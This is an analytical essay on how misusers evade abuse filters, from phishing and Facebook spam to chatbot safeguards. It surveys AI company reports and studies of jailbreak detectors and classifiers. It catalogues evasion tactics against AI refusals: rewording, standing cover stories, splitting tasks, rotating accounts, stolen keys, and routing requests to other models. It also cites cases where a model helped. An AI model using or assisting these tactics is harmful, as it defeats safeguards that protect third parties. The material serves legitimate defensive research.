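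A phishing page can be altered only so much to evade a detector, because it must still convince the victim. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a commercial detector, most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Many participants easily recognised the crude pages as fakes, but some of the better ones fooled almost everyone, including IT experts. An operator with limited time should start with the pages that get past the detector and also fool people.

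Large operators use several layers of checks rather than a single classifier. According to Sculley, Pohl and colleagues' *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (2011), Google used several tiers of automated and semi-automated checks on advertisements because false positives and false negatives were both harmful. In Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, the first layers stop large-scale attacks, such as attempts to learn the filter's rules by trying many variations. The last layer uses more complex models on the few items that reach it. Because the final decision combines several layers and is delayed, spammers have trouble working out what caused a block.

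### Scoring an account by its connections

Facebook built another system to find abusive accounts that its other checks had missed. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, explain that it judges an account by the people and things connected to it:

1. Find the account's friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses, and then the people and things connected to those. If there are too many, take a random sample.
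2. Summarise them in more than 20,000 features, such as the average age of the friends' accounts.
3. Use a neural network to condense these features into a much shorter list of numbers. The network learns from more than 30 million accounts that simpler rules or user reports have labelled as abusive, along with a large sample of apparently harmless ones.
4. Score the account with a second classifier, which learns from 240,000 accounts that human reviewers have labelled.

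The system does not use the account's own features, such as its age and what it posts. In an earlier experiment, a model learned that spammers often post links and then flagged almost everyone who posted one. Spammers could have evaded that model by writing the link across a photograph.

A person can easily change their own profile but not other people's. Suppose a spammer's account has 20 fake friends whose accounts are one month old, and five real friends whose accounts are five years old. The average age is about 13 months. To raise it to four years, the spammer would need 79 real friends. If one person in five accepts a request from a stranger, that takes about 395 requests, of which 316 fail. That many refusals would trigger Facebook's other systems, and the spammer would still have changed only one of the 20,000 features.

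Attackers could instead connect hundreds of fake accounts to each other. Xu and colleagues point out that such a group looks suspicious if it has no outside links, and that links to real people bring in data the attackers don't control. An attacker might also try to get an innocent person banned by sending them friend requests from abusive accounts. The system ignores requests the victim doesn't accept, and one bad friend won't trigger a ban, but someone who accepts many such requests is at some risk.

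The method doesn't suit every kind of abuse, because accounts with few connections provide little evidence. The researchers also excluded real people who break the rules from their own accounts, so the results do not show whether the system would catch a dealer who uses a personal profile.

Chatbot accounts have no friendships to examine, but people who repeatedly open new accounts may reuse a device, an internet address or a payment card. Facebook's system already used the first two. Shared details of this kind are weaker evidence than friendships, because everyone in a university or an office may share an internet address.

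### How well it worked in use

Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had passed Facebook's early checks. It caught 50% of the abusive accounts when its threshold was set for 95% precision, meaning that 95% of its flags were correct. A conventional classifier, which used each account's own behaviour, could not reach that precision at any threshold. On a random sample that also included accounts caught by Facebook's other systems, the new system found 98% of the abusive accounts at the same precision. The 50% figure is more useful because the system was meant to find accounts the others missed.

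To measure the effect in use, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users a day for a month and found that, on average, 3.8% of accounts were abusive. The researchers then added the accounts that only the new system had caught, and estimated that the share would have been 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%.

The estimate assumes that attackers would have opened the same number of accounts without the system. If they replaced some of the accounts they lost, part of the 5.2% existed only because of the removals, and the true reduction was smaller. If the system discouraged some attackers altogether, the true reduction was larger.

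Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detectors within hours, but the company had received no reports of them adapting to this one in more than two years. However, published measurements of its accuracy over time cover only one month. Facebook also retrained the system regularly, so its record doesn't show how long a fixed version would have lasted.

Precision during that month never fell below 97%. Facebook credited the system with removing hundreds of millions of accounts. At 97% precision, every 100 million removals would include about three million mistakes. Account holders could complete a challenge or ask for human review, but the paper does not report how many innocent people regained their accounts.

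Small trials can make a new filter look better than it is. If a filter protects only 1% of users, an attacker can ignore it and keep targeting the other 99%. Attackers adapt only after the operator launches the filter widely, and its performance may then drop. To measure a filter better, Facebook sometimes uses a holdout group, a random sample of flagged accounts that it leaves alone for a while to see whether they commit the expected abuse. This lets some abuse happen, so the company doesn't do it for every kind of abuse. A chatbot company could test a spam filter this way, but doing so with requests about dangerous pathogens would be reckless.

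The system used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but it saved more than that by removing so many abusive accounts. It also reduced the human work needed to detect them by 15% to 20%. These savings may help explain why Facebook kept it running.

Even a good detector removes only the accounts the operator wants to remove, which may be why the openly pro-Islamic State accounts that McCafferty tracked on Facebook stayed up.

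### Identity checks on sellers and uploaders

An identity check makes a banned account harder to replace. In the earlier model of repeated tries, with a 2% ban risk, five tries were worthwhile for someone using a disposable account that cost 10 to replace. If an identity check raised that cost to 200, only two tries would be worthwhile. For a chatbot user, whose tries cost almost nothing, the check would reduce the number from seven to three.

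Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces in the United States to verify the details of sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods, totalling $5,000 or more, within a year. A seller could avoid verification by splitting sales among several accounts, unless the marketplace links those accounts.

Websites can also verify everyone who uploads material. In December 2020 the pornography site Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library. The size of the removal shows how much material was unverified, but not how much was illegal or how much reappeared on sites that don't verify uploaders. A better measurement would compare the amount of confirmed illegal material on Pornhub and its competitors before and after the removal.

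Identity checks also make other people's accounts more attractive to steal. Stein and colleagues observed that attackers who could not use fake accounts usually turned to hijacked ones, which they used more carefully because these were more valuable. Hijackers can also get a victim to pass a check for them. When Facebook asked users to solve a puzzle to prove they were human, a malicious program called Koobface showed the puzzle to the computer's owner and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it, which many did.

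### Trusted access to AI models

AI companies have begun to use identity checks to decide who can get help with sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company started such a programme in February. A request to find weaknesses in code may be worded the same way whether the person asking wants to fix them or exploit them.

By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced further levels of access. The table combines these levels with the identity requirements described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

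| Type of user | Checks | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | No special check | Standard models and safeguards |
| Verified individual | Government identity document and other identity checks; since September 2026, a hardware-backed passkey | Fewer blocks on security work that could be harmless or harmful |
| Vetted security company, organisation or researcher | Further evidence of defensive work | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to help analyse software without its source code |

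Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's move as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted it with Anthropic's approach. Anthropic was still blocking penetration testing on Fable 5 when it relaunched the model.

The passkey requirement addresses account hijacking. A hardware-backed passkey is a login credential stored on a physical device, so a thief can't log in with a stolen password alone. Members who don't set one up lose their special access but keep their ordinary access. The passkey doesn't stop a verified member from misusing the model or lending the device to someone else.

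OpenAI therefore still monitors trusted users and forbids them to create malware, steal data or test systems without permission. It also warns that it may limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose requests it does not store, and for those who use its models through another company's platform, because it may not know who these customers are or what they want. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 has a similar purpose.

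OpenAI's two announcements give no figures for misuse before and after the programme began, or for the number of verified members later removed. The growth in membership shows that many people want access, but not that the checks work. In *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, Yubico praises the new requirement as an industry standard, but it sells the devices.

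### What verification costs honest users

Identity checks can leave honest people who don't pass them worse off. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with security work, and ten are malicious. A check excludes nine of the malicious users, but it also excludes 198 of the 990 honest ones because they lack the right documents or don't want to share them.

| Group | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
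|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the check | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Verified | 792 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Unverified | 198 | 9 | 4.3% |

If the company considers one harmful answer 50 times as bad as one wrongly blocked request, it should block any group in which more than about 2% of users are malicious. It would have answered everyone before the check but should now answer only the verified users, so 198 honest people lose help they used to get. They are likely to include students, hobbyists and pseudonymous researchers.

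Some people may be unable to pass verification whatever documents they provide. According to Yubico, OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. That could keep out attackers backed by hostile governments, but also security professionals in those jurisdictions who need to protect their own systems.

Verified users give up some privacy. A company that holds both their identity documents and their requests knows who is investigating which weaknesses, and a thief who stole those records could learn about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Keeping records for a shorter time reduces this risk but makes misuse that unfolds slowly harder to detect. Businesses that have promised clients not to let anyone store the clients' data may have to break that promise or do without the more permissive model.

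## What is known of people who try to misuse deployed AI

Outside researchers can collect drug advertisements but not other people's chatbot conversations, so most public knowledge of real misuse comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of such accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds more than 40 cases from December 2025 to August 2026, involving spies, extortionists, propagandists, weapons engineers and rival AI companies.

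### Whom the companies describe

Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Suppose a model refuses forbidden requests from 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 give up, 900 try a few other wordings and leave, and 100 keep trying for weeks. Investigators with time to describe twenty cases will probably take them all from those 100, and readers may conclude that refusals stop nobody.

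Like collections of advertisements, the reports miss the most successful disguises, so they can't show how often people persist after a refusal or how often they succeed. Like the recordings of Roblox chats, they are better evidence of what some people do and, occasionally, in what order.

A company also sees only the part of an operation that takes place on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who drafted emails offering paid consulting work to American officials. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent any of the emails.

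Companies also have commercial reasons to present themselves well. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models, and it benefits if customers believe that its safeguards work. As with Facebook's account of its own defences, Anthropic's admissions of failure are more convincing than its claims of success. In one surveillance case, it concedes that Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

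### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Someone who writes working malware can therefore get a high score without attacking anyone. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

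Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. For detection to explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to find and document a higher-risk account, relative to a lower-risk one, which would be a large change in half a year. But the researchers selected only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so a change in what investigators wrote down could have had a similar effect. The score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, and a more capable model may contribute more to the same request.

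Users also asked more often for help finding accounts inside a network and automatically copying data out of it, and less often for help with phishing or building tools. This shift suggests that some of the rise was real, since both growing activities imply that the user had already broken in. The study also claims that the number of attackers is growing, but its evidence for this is weaker because a selected group of banned accounts cannot show how many others there were.

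Counting an account's suspicious techniques was a poor way to find the most dangerous users. The median user asked for help with 16 techniques. A group that Anthropic had linked to a state-sponsored espionage campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision.

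More than four-fifths of the users wanted help evading detection, mostly by the security software on their victims' computers. The study does not describe how they got past Claude's refusals; the individual cases are more useful for that.

### After a refusal

The table counts cases in five Anthropic and OpenAI reports, published between August 2025 and September 2026, where a refusal, block or ban clearly came first. One operation appears in two rows.

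| What the user did next | Clear cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded the request or gave an innocent reason | At least 3 | An election-manipulation business agreed on milder wording with Claude |
| Split the task into harmless-looking parts | At least 3 | A malware developer asked for ordinary web-development work |
| Returned on new accounts | At least 3 | A research platform was back within days of a ban |
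| Used another model | At least 4 | The same platform sent refused requests to a competitor |

These are about a dozen of roughly 70 cases. Most of the other descriptions do not say what happened after a refusal, and some cases may not have involved one. The sample is too small and selective to show which response is most common, but it does show that all four occur and that different kinds of users rely on them.

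### Milder wording

The election-manipulation business was an Istanbul technology company that sold a platform for influencing Malaysian voters. Claude recognised one of the company's documents as material for political defamation and refused to continue. The operator then negotiated more acceptable wording and went on building the same system.

A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio journalists partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the propagandist gave the weighting a neutral name and kept it. In China, a user with links to the police asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but the user prompted it again and got guidance that named ten private citizens for official "control".

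Google has described the same habit among users of its Gemini models. According to its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a China-linked hacker asked Gemini to help find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a security contest, got an answer, and used the same excuse for later requests.

People who misuse AI can reuse one excuse across many requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month with the help of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The extortionist put a cover story about authorised security testing in a file of standing instructions that the tool reads, so they did not need to invent a new excuse for each request. Trusted-access programmes try to check claims of authorisation like this one.

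Refusals sometimes changed what a user produced even when the user persisted. The propagandist in the Central African Republic also wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda was still false, but it may have been less dangerous to those people.

Other users barely disguised what they were doing. Anthropic describes an unnamed person in rural Bangladesh who ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that asked Claude for fabricated stories in batches. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. This fits the first prediction, that evaders use the easiest trick that works.

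### Smaller pieces

Splitting a malicious task into smaller requests takes more work, but it exploits a filter that checks each request separately. An Iranian developer of malware and fake login pages used free Claude accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards did worse when the developer divided the work into web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions.

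Suppose a filter passes an openly malicious request for a forbidden project 10% of the time. If the user splits the project into eight parts that each look innocent enough to pass 95% of the time, the chance that all eight pass at the first attempt is about 66%. A blocked part does little to stop the project if the user can reword the request or write that part without help.

OpenAI saw a similar case in 2025. After ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking criminal's direct requests, the criminal asked for separate pieces of code, such as a routine for reading saved browser passwords, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says that such requests are not inherently malicious. A programmer writing a legitimate password manager might ask for similar code. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging each exchange in isolation.

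Weapons engineers in northern Yemen hid what their guidance software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic blocked many of their requests but not all. The engineers test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

In some operations, no individual exchange contained detectable misuse. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and the fraud lay in what the company told its customers and charged them. Only evidence from outside the conversations, such as the company's accounts and apps, could distinguish the operation from a legitimate service.

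Splitting has no close equivalent in a marketplace advertisement, because the buyer has to see the whole offer. It resembles how the children on Roblox spread a blocked word over several lines. In both cases the recipient, a friend or the user's own computer, can reassemble the pieces.

### New accounts

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the network that relayed the requests. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further.

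Large operations may have replacement accounts ready before they need them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's reasoning for training its own models, and quickly moved its traffic to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a work report in which propagandists planned backup Facebook accounts and discussed how to prevent the site from linking their activity. Islamic State supporters kept spare Facebook accounts six years earlier.

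People who return often change the behaviour they think gave them away. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 came back to ChatGPT but generated far fewer images. A French government agency noticed the same decline and dated it to the publication of reports by OpenAI and Meta. Scammers asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after people online began to treat them as a sign of AI writing. Publishing a detection method can help other companies, but people who misuse AI also learn from it what to change.

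### Other models

The virology platform's developer also avoided Claude's refusals altogether by having the platform send sensitive biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Before releasing a new version, the developer ran a test that failed if any of these requests reached Claude. Claude had written much of the code because the developer described the problem as excessive refusals.

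Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, first tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to Anthropic, it gave up when Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found matching posts on several websites, but hardly anyone had viewed them. There is no way to tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more effective.

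In another case, the people behind an influence operation moved to Claude after OpenAI closed their accounts in 2024. OpenAI linked the two operations using details that Anthropic published in 2025. Without both companies' reports, the two operations would have looked like separate cases.

These moves are good evidence that the fifth prediction, displacement when a close substitute exists, applies to chatbots. They also show that displacement need not be complete, so a company that drives someone to a worse model may still prevent some of the harm. A researcher working on bird flu's adaptation to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic believes that its biology classifiers had kept the researcher from using its stronger models for this work, and that the researcher therefore got mainly clerical help.

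Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its even more capable Mythos models. Strict filters may have driven attackers elsewhere, as Zhipu's conduct suggests. But Anthropic's report covers only about three months of Fable's existence and would not include the attackers who were best at hiding.

### Feedback, sharing and plain speech

Chatbots answer quickly enough for people to test tricks in very large numbers. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

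AI can also speed up evasion of other people's filters. A Russian espionage group had software agents repeatedly test its malware against security products and rewrite it until none detected it. Each new detection rule used to give antivirus companies some time, because attackers had to respond by hand. Both cases fit the prediction that faster feedback speeds up adaptation, although neither includes a comparison group that received slower feedback.

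Jailbreaks spread between communities more slowly. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that websites for sharing prompts lagged behind forums by 23 days on average, and that some users asked others to keep their prompts private. These requests make sense if people expect a popular trick to stop working sooner, as the fourth prediction assumes.

Organisations share methods internally too. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual for its staff that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. Members of an Iranian opposition network used a shared AI agent whose memory files held lists of banned words and advice on avoiding detection. New members of either group could start with methods their colleagues had already tested.

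People who misuse AI in similar ways have not always learned from each other. They may find the same solution because they face the same obstacle with the same tool. Two Iranian surveillance units, for example, independently used Claude to solve the same technical problems. Anthropic says that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by the same unusual method, but it does not say whether one learned it from the other.

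The legibility limit, which restrains sellers and propagandists, is hard to find in these cases. Users mostly wrote in plain language because the model had to understand them and nobody else was supposed to be reading. Iranian propagandists hid their location behind foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Disguising what a piece of software is for can also make the model's help less suitable. The Yemeni engineers presumably accepted that drawback, but Anthropic does not report how much it slowed them down.

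There is also little evidence on whether evasion declines when enforcement weakens. The undisguised requests from Bangladesh fit what one would expect from a user who meets no resistance, but that user may never have disguised requests in the first place. A better test would count disguised requests from the same users before and after a company loosens a filter. Anthropic could have run this test when it relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards.

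### Stolen and resold access

A banned user can use someone else's account instead of opening a new one. Companies that build products on an AI model identify themselves with a key, a long password that their software sends with each request. Thieves find these keys in published code, mobile apps and hacked computers. Anthropic says that whoever holds a stolen key can sell it or use the model for free, and that the key hides them because their activity appears to come from its owner.

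A French-speaking political hacker attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners'. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

As with hijacked social media accounts, when a stolen key is banned, its owner bears most of the loss. In the earlier model of repeated tries, seven tries were worthwhile for a chatbot user with a 2% ban risk and an account that cost 10 to replace. If another stolen key costs only 1, nine tries are worthwhile.

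Resellers cause a related problem by mixing many people's requests in one account. One Claude account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. A company that counts flags on such an account cannot tell whether they all came from one customer. Banning the account cuts off every customer, but they can all move to the reseller's next one.

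A large reseller can also spread its traffic thinly across many accounts. The last column of the table shows Anthropic's figures for four Chinese companies divided by the number of accounts and days.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
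| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |

An account that sends six requests a day is harder to notice than one that sends 860, because it looks like an ordinary customer. Anthropic now tries to attribute whole groups of accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require an identity check when it sees signs of resale.

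Buyers of illicit AI access, like buyers of drugs, cannot easily check what they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic passwords, which the group sold to other resellers. The customers could not easily complain to Anthropic, because they had been buying illicit access. The criminals Gambetta describes faced the same risk of fraud. A chatbot user who needs no partner avoids that risk only while dealing directly with the AI company.

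Some people go to great lengths to reach one particular model. A Russian-speaking extortionist tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by similar means. The extortionist wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen approaches that failed. This person evidently did not consider a publicly available model a close enough substitute.

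### Selling an AI without filters

Microsoft sued one group of sellers, a network it calls Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter AI services. They then altered what the services would do and resold access with instructions for making forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft groups the members into those who created the tools, those who supplied them and those who used them.

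Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 it named four of the alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members reacted by blaming one another and speculating about who had been identified, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. These reactions show that the case alarmed them, as the fake attack-for-hire sites had alarmed the attack-for-hire trade. Microsoft did not report how many customers stopped making such images or found another supplier.

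Other sellers offer their own chatbots under criminal brand names. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services built on large language models and sold or shared in underground marketplaces and elsewhere, and identified only eight underlying models. Some services used models without safeguards, while others sent customers' requests to an ordinary commercial model along with a jailbreak prompt. The researchers recovered 182 of these prompts.

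Services that depend on a commercial model resemble the junk-email shops that depended on a few banks. A seller can invent a new brand in an afternoon, but the company that runs the model can cut off the seller's access, and when a jailbreak stops working, every service that uses it stops too. Sellers who run a downloaded model don't face that pressure.

### "Nudify" services

"Nudify" services use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, usually without the person's consent. Their operators sell to the public, so they have to advertise, and they face the same problems as marketplace sellers. Even if they evade the AI companies' filters, they must still get past those of advertising platforms and app stores.

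In *Taking Action Against Nudify Apps* (2025), Meta announced a lawsuit against Joy Timeline HK, a Hong Kong company it accused of repeatedly evading ad review after Meta had removed its ads. Meta said that some advertisers used innocent pictures to get past its nudity detector, and that others quickly registered new web addresses when it blocked the old ones. The attack-for-hire services and the sellers who kept their offer out of the text used similar tricks.

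The dating-app company that used Claude was similarly skilled at deceiving app stores. Its apps contained a display that appeared only while a store was reviewing them, and it varied the code of more than 20 apps so that software would not recognise them as copies. It could also hide a page that sent customers to outside payment companies. A store that inspects an app only once, before release, may therefore see something that customers never do. The company would find it harder to anticipate a later check from an ordinary phone.

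An operator who sells to the public is easier to find than someone who generates the same images at home, because platforms can follow the advertisement to a website, a payment account and sometimes a company. Tracing advertisements does little about a person who downloads the software and uses it privately.

### Models that nobody can switch off

For someone banned by a chatbot company, the most complete form of displacement is switching to an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The user needs no account, and no company sees the requests. Any safeguards the developer trained into the model last only until someone removes them.

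A consultant in Mali appears to have planned for losing access to Claude. Working with the state intelligence service, the consultant used Claude to design a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write a dossier on any phone number. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped further design work but could not affect the system already in use. A Chinese military researcher likewise used Claude to help build targeting software and connected it to a model on an internal network.

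The user who asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against Takaichi described a much larger covert influence programme, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The programme relied partly on locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the programme's reports, so other groups may have moved to local models without any AI company noticing.

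Many people who misuse filtered AI services could switch to open models but have not. In June 2026 OpenAI described two influence operations, probably run from China, whose members used ChatGPT despite its ban on Chinese users. They used it to write comments against American data centres and tariffs, which open models can easily do. OpenAI could not determine why they had chosen ChatGPT. They may have found it more convenient. If so, a filtered service can keep some of these users, and a record of what they are doing, even when free alternatives exist.

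Better open models would make leaving more attractive. Anthropic warns that a company can train its own model on Claude's answers and acquire some of Claude's abilities, including dangerous ones, without its safeguards. It reports that this can happen even when the answers contain little about biology or hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but the concern does not depend on its motives. If a developer publishes such a model, people whom Claude refuses today could use many of the same abilities on a computer that no AI company can monitor.

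## Tests of AI misuse filters over time and under attack

An AI misuse filter can fail because users' messages change over time, which researchers call drift, or because someone deliberately looks for a way past it. Researchers measure drift by running a detector on dated messages. Companies measure resistance to attack mostly by paying people to try to break their filters.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

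Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That rise is based on few cases. The researchers averaged the rates over 28-day periods, which contained about 360 jailbreaks on average, so the detector went from missing about one per period to missing about 20. A single jailbreak that became popular late in the year could account for much of the difference.

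The collection's 3,900 jailbreaks also included many repeats. The researchers made 3,000 of them from only 76 texts on the public jailbreak website, pairing each copy with a different harmful request. They didn't know how often people had used each text, so they simulated its popularity from visitors' votes. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, favouring the texts with the most votes about half the time, as a beginner might, and otherwise those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. This is a reasonable guess, but people who seriously misuse chatbots may never have voted on the site.

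### Retraining on a detector's own labels

Paying people to label every new message would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training:

1. People label the first month's messages, and the detector learns from them.
2. The detector labels the messages that arrive during the next week.
3. The researchers treat those labels as correct, add the messages to all the earlier ones, and retrain the detector.
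4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 every week.

Suppose a detector is retrained on its own labels, and a new jailbreak combines half of an old one with a new half. The detector recognises the old half, labels the whole text a jailbreak, and so learns to detect the new half too. If someone later drops the old half, the retrained detector can still catch the text, while one that was never retrained would probably miss it. But if a new jailbreak has nothing in common with the old ones, the detector labels it harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label.

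With weekly self-training, the miss rate was 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with about 4% for the fixed detector. Retraining with human labels for every message did no better. The next table shows how the miss rate changed when the researchers started with fewer labels or retrained less often.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | False positive rate | Fixed detector | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on own labels |
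|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

Monthly self-training barely helped when the detector started with only a week of human labels. When it started with a full month of them, it did equally well on the final month's data whether the researchers retrained it weekly or monthly, so the amount of initial labels seems to matter more than how often the detector is retrained. Retraining on only the half of the messages that the detector was least sure about raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly worse than never retraining.

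Real traffic would be a harder test. About one message in six in this collection was a jailbreak, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would learn from about 20 harmless messages mislabeled as jailbreaks, alongside nearly 3,900 real ones. If only one message in a thousand were a jailbreak, the detector would flag 997 real jailbreaks and 999 harmless messages in a million, so about half of the examples it learned from as jailbreaks would be harmless.

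Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could send many messages that it wrongly passed, and so train it to treat them as safe. The data cover only reusable jailbreaks that fit in a single message, whereas many of the people in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports split a task into parts or reworded a particular request. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about drift but little evidence about determined attackers. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, found that keeping up with drift and resisting deliberate evasion were largely separate problems.

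### A monitor that looks for effects

Piet and colleagues' second system tests what a suspected jailbreak does rather than how it is worded. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system separates the user's request from the text around it. It then replaces that request with ten other forbidden requests, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak, because it works across different requests. If the chatbot refuses, or keeps answering the original request, the text probably isn't a reusable jailbreak.

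At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, and the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. But the monitor did much better than the detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the collection. Of those that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the detector caught 10% and 14%.

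The monitor needs a harmful answer before it can start, so it is better at finding new tricks than at blocking them. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts. A false positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic bans.

### Paying people to attack a filter

Anthropic designed its constitutional classifiers to stop attackers who adapt. A language model writes their training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution". Software then translates and rewords the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The company can cover a new danger by changing the list, without waiting for real attacks.

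Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype filter by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a real product.

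The best attempts mostly exploited the grading scheme. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points by mentioning many things. This fits the prediction that evaders use the easiest trick that works.

With a later version of the classifiers, the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than without them, and needed 23.7% more compute to run. The classifiers cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Testing against a fixed set of jailbreaks gives weaker evidence than testing with human attackers, who can adapt to a new filter.

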